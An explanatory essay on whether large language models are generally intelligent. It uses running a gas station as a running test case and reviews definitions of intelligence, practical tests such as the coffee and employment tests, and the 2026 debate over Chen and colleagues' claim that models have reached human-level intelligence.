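# Are large language models general intelligence? What running a gas station and other everyday work can show

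## What the question is and what its terms mean

A large language model is a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numerical settings. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use software tools. Some researchers think the best models are already generally intelligent, meaning competent at many different kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Others answer that a generally intelligent system could do ordinary practical work. Put simply, they disagree about whether a model that can prove theorems is generally intelligent if it cannot run a gas station.

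The part about theorems needs no hedging. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof consists of around 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Yates, also a mathematician, expects people to look back on it as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest thing human minds do.

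In early 2025 that was still a joke. The essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* opens with Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. A mathematician who commented under the essay argued that settling a major conjecture requires managing complexity, judging which approach to pursue, learning along the way and coming up with something new, which would make it a broader skill than chess. The commenter allowed that a machine might settle one by a more brute-force route. Roughly the same abilities appear in the essay's list of what models lack. So proving a theorem and running a gas station for a month may draw on the same ability or on different ones, and people who disagree about that usually disagree about what general intelligence is.

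### From text predictor to agent

Training starts with a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The model receives a string of words and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's settings to improve its predictions. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, described the goal as predicting what comes next in an interview in Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), and added that an understanding of language appears along the way. Further training rewards the model for following instructions and working through problems in steps. The result is still a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text.

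Ordinary use does not change the model's settings. The model can use only what it retained from training and what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. A model that handled a fuel delivery on Tuesday has no information about it on Friday unless other software puts the record back in the context window.

That other software is the scaffold. LangChain's *Agents*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building on language models, explains that models need one because by themselves they "just output text". Suppose a model has to keep a gas station supplied. The scaffold sends it a text containing instructions, a list of tools and the latest tank reading. The model writes back the name of a tool and an input for it, such as the ordering tool and a quantity of regular. The scaffold places the order, adds the supplier's answer to the text and sends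 it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished. A model working towards a goal in such a loop is an agent. LangChain's *Concepts* contrasts an agent, in which the model picks the steps, with a chain, in which a programmer fixes their sequence beforehand.

An agent's performance depends on both the model and the scaffold. If the agent orders the same delivery twice, the model may have reasoned badly, or the scaffold may have discarded the note about the first order.

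### What people mean by a reasoning engine

The phrase "reasoning engine" is older than language models. It used to mean a program that draws conclusions by applying logical rules to a store of facts. Its current use dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in a Good Morning America interview that the models should be thought of as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". He also said he hoped the model would become a reasoning engine over time, so he was partly describing it and partly stating a goal.

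Two weeks later, Every's *GPT-4 Is a Reasoning Engine* (2023) brought it to a wider audience. In it, the company's co-founder Dan Shipper reported hearing Altman make the same point at an investors' event. Shipper asked GPT-4 who he was, and it said he had founded companies he had nothing to do with. With web search switched on, the same model answered correctly. Shipper concluded that training on the internet mostly improves a model's reasoning and adds much less to its knowledge. One anecdote isn't enough to support that conclusion, but it does show that a wrong answer may come from missing information rather than bad inference. LangChain adopted the phrase to describe a model's role inside an agent. By June 2025, Altman was calling the use of models as databases "sort of ridiculous" and describing his ideal as a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, a trillion tokens (fragments of words)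 of context and every tool imaginable (BigDATAwire, 2025).

If a model is a reasoning engine, then running a gas station tests it together with records, senses, hands and a lasting memory, none of which the engine includes. Someone who thinks models are generally intelligent can therefore attribute a failure to the missing parts. A critic can reply that good reasoning includes noticing what you don't know and going to find out. *If AGI Means Everything People Do* counted this among the weaknesses of models in early 2025. They were poor at judging when to ask for help, finding the relevant item in a large volume of email, and learning a new job. The experts behind the essay broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome, and expected this to require significant changes in how models are built.

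### Definitions of general intelligence, and what each implies for the gas station

Some people think general intelligence doesn't exist, so there is nothing to define. The psychologist Alison Gopnik takes this view of both machines and people in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that being good at one can make you worse at another. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they plan badly. If she is right, we can list what a model does well and badly, including how well it runs a gas station, but there is no further fact about whether it is generally intelligent.

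The broadest definition in use comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who distilled the definitions of earlier experts into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and sends out actions. Goals enter through a reward, a number that tells the agent how well things are going. The formal version is

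$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight and simple environments count the most.

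Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue does superbly in one environment and badly in nearly all others, so it scores very low, below even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

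On this definition, a gas station is one environment among infinitely many. An agent that fails there loses only a little of its score, and a program that could run gas stations and do nothing else would be as narrow as Deep Blue. Taken literally, the formula gives a gas station almost no weight compared with a simple game. An environment that takes twenty more bits to describe than the game counts for about a millionth as much, and a gas station takes far more than twenty extra bits. Nobody can calculate the score, because $K$ is not computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The informal definition has lasted better than the equation, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes it among the definitions it reviews.

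Legg and Hutter also argue that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while intelligence shows in how quickly an agent adapts. A model's mistakes in its first week at the station would therefore mean little, but the same mistakes in its tenth week would mean a lot. They separate intelligence from luck with a story about a man who offers a player one $10 note after another. Answering "yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth round, when, unknown to the player, "yes" gets him shot. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, and a sensible manager can likewise lose money. Their definition does not require a particular kind of body, because everything between agent and environment passes as signals. A manager that only sends messages to staff therefore qualifies as an agent, just as a robot that mops the floor does.

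In a 2005 passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for AI. Programs would have to be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. His sample of jobs includes financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, retail salesperson and lodging manager. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts his goal and quotes the part of the proposal that people tend to leave out. Nilsson wanted "educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands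 of jobs that people do, rather than a special machine for each job.

Running a gas station is plainly the sort of work Nilsson (2008) had in mind in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, and its physical tasks count in full. But he took his sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, so performance in one of them shows very little. A failure would matter more if it came from lacking a skill that many other jobs also need, such as keeping track of stock or dealing with strangers. The word "educable" makes the test easier by allowing the candidate training, as any new employee may have, and harder by barring engineers from rebuilding it for the job.

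The dominant definition in current debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning general intelligence in a machine at about the human level, excludes physical abilities. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term caught on around the early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. She said that as machines continued to struggle with handling objects, the common definitions gradually dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argue that present models already qualify, similarly define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility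 and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter is harder to classify because it refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" without specifying whether that includes manual work.

Only part of running a gas station counts under a cognitive definition. Setting prices and calming an angry customer are cognitive tasks, so selling fuel below cost by mistake counts against a model. Mopping up spilled fuel is not, so a model without hands can't be faulted for failing to do it. Some tasks are harder to classify, such as noticing the spill. A defender also has some room, because of the word "almost", to treat the whole job as an exception, provided that it really is an isolated one.

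Intelligence can also be defined as the ability to learn new things, as one of the people behind the ARC-AGI puzzles does in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. To solve one of these puzzles, which the researcher François Chollet designed, a model has to learn a small new skill from the question itself and then use it. By this definition, the evidence of a model's intelligence would be how well it handled an unfamiliar business, and running a gas station would prove nothing if it already knew how.

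### Practical tests beside Turing's

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025, but this barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) had already listed complaints that the test focuses too much on language and has no grounding in the physical world.

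Practical standards had also been around for decades. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car. A few years after 2000, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test. The robot knocks at the door of a stranger who has no special knowledge of robots, explains itself, finds the kitchen and whatever coffee equipment is there, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. They estimated that a ten-year-old could pass in most homes after a week of practice, and they considered the test a special case of Nilsson's.

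Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "new Turing test" in which an AI must turn $100,000 of seed capital into $1,000,000 of profit. Unlike the coffee test, it doesn't require a body. *If AGI Means Everything People Do* lists the likely difficulties as of early 2025, including choosing a good idea, knowing when to abandon it, hiring, and not getting swindled once people realised they were dealing with an AI.

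The test most similar to running a gas station is running a snack shop, which Appelo proposes in *AGI—Complex, Not Complicated*. His example is King's Day in the Netherlands, when children sell home-made cookies and orange juice in the street. He argues that the problems in AI benchmarks are complicated but static, whereas running a stall is simple but keeps changing, because the crowd may be bigger than expected, or someone may haggle or steal the cash. He would say AGI has arrived when a machine can run a snack shop, protect its goods while it goes off to recharge, and end the day with a modest profit. He adds that any human over six can do this. That overstates what six-year-olds can do, since by his own account the children get their stock from their parents' kitchens, and one day at a stall is much easier than a year of running a shop. His distinction between static and changing problems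 holds up without the claim about children.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, describes the most recent and most carefully specified of these proposals, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The candidate, which may be a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. The work might be training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng keeps the work secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see. They could do the same with a published gas station test.

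Minsky, Nilsson and Wozniak all set their practical standards for machine intelligence years before large language models existed. Defenders of the models sometimes accuse critics of moving the goalposts, but that charge fits practical work rather badly. It fits some other cases, chess above all. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued, as Scientific American reports, that people redefine real intelligence whenever machines meet the old definition. Mitchell's history suggests that definitions also became easier to meet when they dropped the physical tasks that machines kept failing.

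### Simulation, human hands and robot bodies

When someone reports that an AI ran a shop, the sentence can describe three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the model does | Who or what does the physical work | What besides the model's judgement can cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated business | Reads and writes text; software calculates the sales, deliveries and customers | Nobody; there is none | Unrealistic rules in the simulation, or a poor scaffold |
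| Real business with human hands | Makes the decisions and sends instructions | Employees or contractors | Staff who misunderstand or do not report back, real market conditions, or a poor scaffold |
| Robot body | Directs a machine that has to see, move and handle things | The robot | Cameras, grippers, batteries and the software that controls movement |

A simulated gas station is cheap, and researchers can run it a hundred times from the same starting conditions, unlike a real one. However, its customers want only what the programmer thought of. When a model manages a real station with human staff, the customers and the money are real, and some people lie to get a discount. But competent staff quietly fix the model's mistakes. If the model forgets to order milk and the cashier buys some on the way to work, the accounts will overstate how well the model did. Using a robot instead removes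 that help, but the robot may drop the coffee pot even when the model's plan was good.

Adams and colleagues saw the value of separating these abilities well before language models had any of them. Alongside the coffee test, they proposed a virtual student that attends a real high-school class. The student does not have to process video or keep its balance. Equipment converts the classroom into symbols, and hidden people do the perceiving where the equipment isn't good enough. They wanted to study learning and reasoning without waiting for robotics to catch up, which is also the reason for having people do physical work for a language model.

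The practical tests fall on different sides of this division. Wozniak's and Appelo's need a robot. Suleyman's could have people do the physical work, and Ng's involves real work but no physical work. Nilsson's covers both kinds of work, because his list includes proofreaders and dishwashers. The gas station question is ambiguous because "run" can describe an owner who sets the prices from an office across town and never touches a pump, or a person working the night shift alone, whose duties include physical work such as unblocking the toilet.

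## The argument over whether language models are already generally intelligent

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* that present models have reached the human level. The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, and *Nature* published their comment in February 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a weaker claim in 2023, writing in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AI had already achieved the key property of generality. They compared the models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable.

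### The argument step by step

Chen and colleagues start by assuming that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view, held by Alison Gopnik and others, that nobody has it, because they consider it too remote from what most people are arguing about. They say general intelligence requires both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They don't specify exactly how much is enough, and rely on clear cases such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't, although no person can match it at arithmetic.

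Chen and colleagues also reject requirements that they think people add without good reason. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists four. General intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or cover every task, since no individual human manages either. It also doesn't have to work the way a human mind works or exceed human ability. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, but people still count as generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues treat speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition. So a model that lost money running a gas station wouldn't fail their standard for that alone, but the reason for the loss would matter. Their list of domains includes practical reasoning, and a model that let the tanks run dry because it couldn't plan deliveries would be bad at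 that.

Then comes the evidence. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand something. We go by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study at UC San Diego in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.
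- The expert tier asks for gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans ever make.

The February paper claimed only that language models had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November looks like superhuman-tier work, at least within mathematics.

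The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If a new colleague answers hard questions about physics, contract law and cooking, we conclude that she is intelligent, because luck and rote learning explain her answers less well. Chen and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to models.

This is clearest in the expert tier, which groups practical reasoning with olympiad medals. A medal is good evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that the medallist could keep a shop in business.

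### Hawking, the alien and the oracle

Critics often object that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues call this a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call an alien without a body intelligent if it talked to us by radio. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They conclude that the ability to move is separable from general intelligence.

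A language model that runs a gas station by instructing human workers is in roughly the same position Stephen Hawking would have been in if he had owned one. He could not have mopped the forecourt, and nobody would have inferred anything about his mind from that. People would have judged him on the instructions he sent the staff.

Will Conner, in a comment on the Daily Nous report *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks the comparison with Hawking misses the point. As Conner understands it, people who say general intelligence requires a body usually mean that it requires taking in feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, as Hawking did, not that flesh is special. Conner finds it misleading to compare Hawking to a brain in a vat, because he was an embodied human being who made his own decisions with technological help. Hawking had also grown up able-bodied, so Conner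 argues that his case can't show us what a mind would be like if it had never moved.

Conner is right about Hawking, but the point about feedback is a weaker objection to models now that they work as agents. An agent that orders fuel reads the supplier's reply and can change its next order, which is feedback even though it arrives as text. How well a model adapts over several weeks is a separate question. Arguments about bodies can't settle it, so someone has to test it by putting a model in charge of something and watching what it does.

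In the same discussion, Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric to demand tasks that involve movement, even though their own definition is anthropocentric because it covers almost all human cognitive tasks. Story counts motor control among the core cognitive abilities of humans, and the alien on the radio lacks it. He thinks the alien may well be intelligent without having AGI as Chen and colleagues define it.

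They could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, or point to the word "almost". But picking up a full cup takes a great deal of processing that looks like cognition, and either way, a definition that leaves such skills out supports a smaller conclusion, something like "models have general intelligence for work that a person could do by text". That conclusion would still be remarkable, and it is probably the one they should have drawn.

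The other objection, about goals, is that models don't start anything unless someone sets them going. Chen and colleagues accept this but answer that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They say that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers whenever anyone consulted it would be intelligent, although it never began anything itself. Conner thinks this needs more argument, and finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them flexibly. Someone who believes this will not agree that the oracle has general intelligence, so the example mostly restates the disagreement.

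At a gas station, some kinds of autonomy are easy to supply from outside. The owner can set the overall goal, and a scaffold can call the model every hour. But if the fuel in a tank falls faster overnight than sales can explain, somebody has to recognize the need for a new goal, finding the leak. An oracle wouldn't help, because nobody would know to ask it. The Delphi reply may defend the claim that models are intelligent, but it gives no reason to think they can manage anything.

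### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued in the Daily Nous discussion that outward behaviour can't define intelligence or even serve as a criterion for it. His example goes back to Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, in which Block set out to refute the best behavioural definition he could construct. Under that definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

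Block then describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. English has a finite number of words, so the list of all the strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is also finite, though enormous. A team of programmers picks out the strings in which one party's replies all make sense and stores them in the machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

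He extends the example to a robot. Its senses need only register a limited amount of detail, so only a finite number of sequences of sensory input are possible in any given time, and programmers could in principle store a sensible action for each. The robot would then act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation, including running a gas station. Anyone who uses the look-up table to dismiss a model that proves theorems would also have to dismiss a machine that ran a station perfectly for a year.

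Nobody could build the table, which might have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin answers that its size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that an unintelligent system can produce the right outputs. He adds that language models prove such a system can be much smaller. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen and colleagues disagree about.

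Chen and colleagues can give up any purely behavioural definition of intelligence and still keep their inference. Block's lookup table then becomes a rival explanation of a model's good answers, and we can ask how likely it is. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reduces Block's argument to the worry that the machine has merely memorised its behaviour. A programmer thought of every clever reply in Block's machine beforehand, but nobody had done that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that helped to find one can't have been looking it up. Block himself allowed for this case. He wrote that if engineers equip a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a person's is, however much their parents contributed. One reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, even argues that the machine's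 linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent.

Maudlin has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the table. An inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. In a grocery store, a glance is normally enough to tell that something is fruit, but it wouldn't be if we learned that many people had been making convincing imitations. Fluent conversation is likewise good evidence of intelligence in a stranger, because we know the stranger has a human brain and assume they aren't getting their answers from a phone. It is weaker evidence of intelligence in a product that engineers built to converse fluently.

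This seems right, and it makes the Turing-test tier much less useful as evidence. It matters much less for evidence that is hard to fake, because a proof that passes every check is a proof even if it was produced by imitation. Maudlin would still want the machine to reach its results in a way suitably similar to ours, and researchers disagree about whether models do. De Varda and colleagues gave seven tasks to people and to models, and found that the amount of text a model generated while reasoning predicted how long people took. They concluded that the models' reasoning behaviour aligns closely with that of humans. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this conclusion assumes the correlations are causal. Intelligence may not require this similarity anyway. Block imagines Martians who trade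 with us and write for our journals, and whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. We do have another explanation for models, because engineers built them to predict tokens, and this accounts for their output without mentioning understanding. To establish AGI, Vannacci thinks, someone would need evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for. It is hard to see how any physical system could meet that condition, since people would fail it too if neuroscientists ever finished explaining the brain. Token prediction is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't tell us which problems a model will solve. *Six misconceptions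 about large language models* accepts that models predict tokens but denies that the training objective fixes the limits of what the finished system can do. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, admits that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the question doesn't depend on evidence. He says computers can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, just as a stage magician can only simulate magic, however good the tricks. Feser also objects that the definition is circular, since "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as the ones that take intelligence. That objection is reasonable, although it doesn't affect the list of domains. The magic comparison is weaker. A reader pointed out under the post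 that a machine able to do any human job would change the world whether or not it was "really" intelligent. A magician's trick only appears to produce its result, whereas a machine that only seems to reason about tomorrow's fuel order still orders the fuel.

### Approximation, and what AGI used to mean

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short reply in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation for intelligence. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen. They say this doesn't imply any flexible reasoning beyond what the pigeons had practised.

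In their more recent example, researchers asked people and models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and the final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. This is the most useful evidence in the reply, because the same habit would cause trouble in a business. A manager who is just as sure of the fuel level when the gauge is broken will eventually run out of fuel. But this is evidence about behaviour, since the researchers found the difference by giving the models harder cases and looking at the answers, which is how Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines.

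Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that later writers reduced it to broad success on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the older meaning, but it weakens their case. The definition is entirely behavioural because it counts only the rewards that an agent collects, so a large enough look-up table would score very well on it. It also sets no threshold for general intelligence, so nobody can use it to show that a model falls short.

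Critics of the claim have a stronger case on reliability. Marcus, in *no virginia agi is not imminent*, quotes his earlier definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and biases, often assert them confidently, and are still intelligent. In the Daily Nous discussion, Elisa Freschi answered that models can make kinds of mistakes that people don't. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their own knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. If that is true, it matters a lot for a manager, because staff can double-check the things a manager usually gets wrong only if they know what those are.

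Some of the factual claims in the reply are already out of date. When it was written, models had already solved some open problems, including several from Paul Erdős's list. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted these proofs because, following Terence Tao, they attributed them to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, and because some of the problems had stayed open mainly through obscurity. Obscurity can't explain the result on the Riemann hypothesis, which had been famous for well over a century. Recombination might still be part of the explanation, but human mathematicians also build on existing techniques, and doing so evidently doesn't limit a model to minor problems.

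The reply also says that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. There is a mathematical version of this claim in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose authors include the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They argue that a language model's errors pile up exponentially as its output gets longer. LeCun's formula for this is

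$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

where $e$ is the chance of an error at each step and $n$ is the number of steps. Suppose that each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof was one step, and that the model made an error only once in a million lines. The chance of getting through without an error would be about one in 24 million. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Lean rejects a faulty step, however, and the model can try again. Where a checker catches mistakes, then, the pessimism about long chains of reasoning has not held up. A gas station has no such checker for most decisions, and a bad order may go unnoticed until the delivery arrives.

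Their economic evidence is also dated. It includes 2023 studies of how much of people's work AI could do, which reveal little about the models of late 2026. They also cite a forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but most of that period is still to come. The complaint that models depend on people to set up and evaluate their tasks is less dated. The Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with a model, so it doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

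### Two ways of rejecting the question

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger's reply to the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities". If so, the claim that AI has it may be true in one sense and false in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar idea into a theory in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against the assumption that we can rank all minds on one line, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above.

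Suppose someone tests a system on every type of task and combines the results into a weighted score. A different, equally sensible set of weights would give a very different score, and no fact makes one set of weights correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore treat general intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things and worse than human at others. Even within a single domain, a strange intelligence may combine great insight with errors that hardly any person would make.

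Their main example is image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier give an absurd label by altering a picture in ways no person would notice. Critics took this as proof that the programs understood nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody treats them as evidence against human intelligence.

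Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude from this that a bizarre failure at one task, or a small range of tasks, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a brilliant success at one type of task doesn't show that it has broad abilities. By this reasoning, neither the Riemann proof nor a bankrupt gas station would establish whether a language model is generally intelligent.

The rule is sound, but how it applies depends on what counts as a small range. Running a gas station involves handling prices, stock, staff, suppliers and theft, so a model that did badly at all of these would have failed at many different things. The cause of a failure matters too. We would learn very little from a model's failure to read one supplier's badly designed website, but if it lost track of its own decisions after a few days, we should expect the same trouble in any job that lasts longer than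 that. The theory allows for this, since a system that fails in enough environments has less general intelligence, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel decline to name a point at which it has none.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is not particularly difficult nowadays. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much better than other humans.

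Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The two sides judge generality by different standards. People are extremely narrow compared with everything that is computable, but they can learn a great many of the jobs in Nilsson's employment test, while Deep Blue could learn none. The Carlsen example shows that human abilities have limits, which Hassabis and Musk needn't deny. Carlsen still differs from the program that beats him, because he could learn to run a gas station.

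Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. Covering "any task humans can do" still requires a general ability to learn. They nevertheless expect the best results from specialists, and see no reason for one AI to both predict protein structures and fold laundry. In their view, whether a model that proves theorems can also run a gas station matters less than how quickly some system could learn to run one. An engineer might find learning speed more useful to know, but it doesn't address the claim that Chen and colleagues make about present models.

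### The argument that machines can never have it

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, think AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, a complex system that keeps changing and whose behaviour depends on context. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what human intelligence does.

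The formal part of the argument uses ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The example of a process that isn't ergodic comes from Ole Peters, a physicist who works on problems in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across many players is 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But in the long run, a single player's wealth changes by a factor of $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$ a round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, then after a hundred rounds the expected average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

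Machine learning depends on averages over past examples. Training makes the average error on those examples small,

$$\text{training error} = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and each $L$ measures how far the model's answer to one of them is from the right answer. Developers hope that the error on new cases will be small too. Theory supports that hope if the same process generates both the old cases and the new ones. Landgrebe and Smith say that in human affairs it never does, so good results in training guarantee nothing about the future. A gas station illustrates this well enough. A rival opens across the road, or the council closes the road, and last year's sales figures become a poor guide.

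The weak point is the step from "no guarantee" to "impossible", because a model without a guarantee may still do well. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they are materialists, so they accept that at least one physical system can do it. They answer that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for the roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles in a brain. That would be a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle.

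Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critique of an earlier book, doubts that AI needs to copy how the brain works, because researchers mostly want a system that does what the brain does, by whatever method, and its ability only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Rapaport also notes that the book shows at most that known kinds of mathematical model won't work, and doesn't prove that there are no other kinds.

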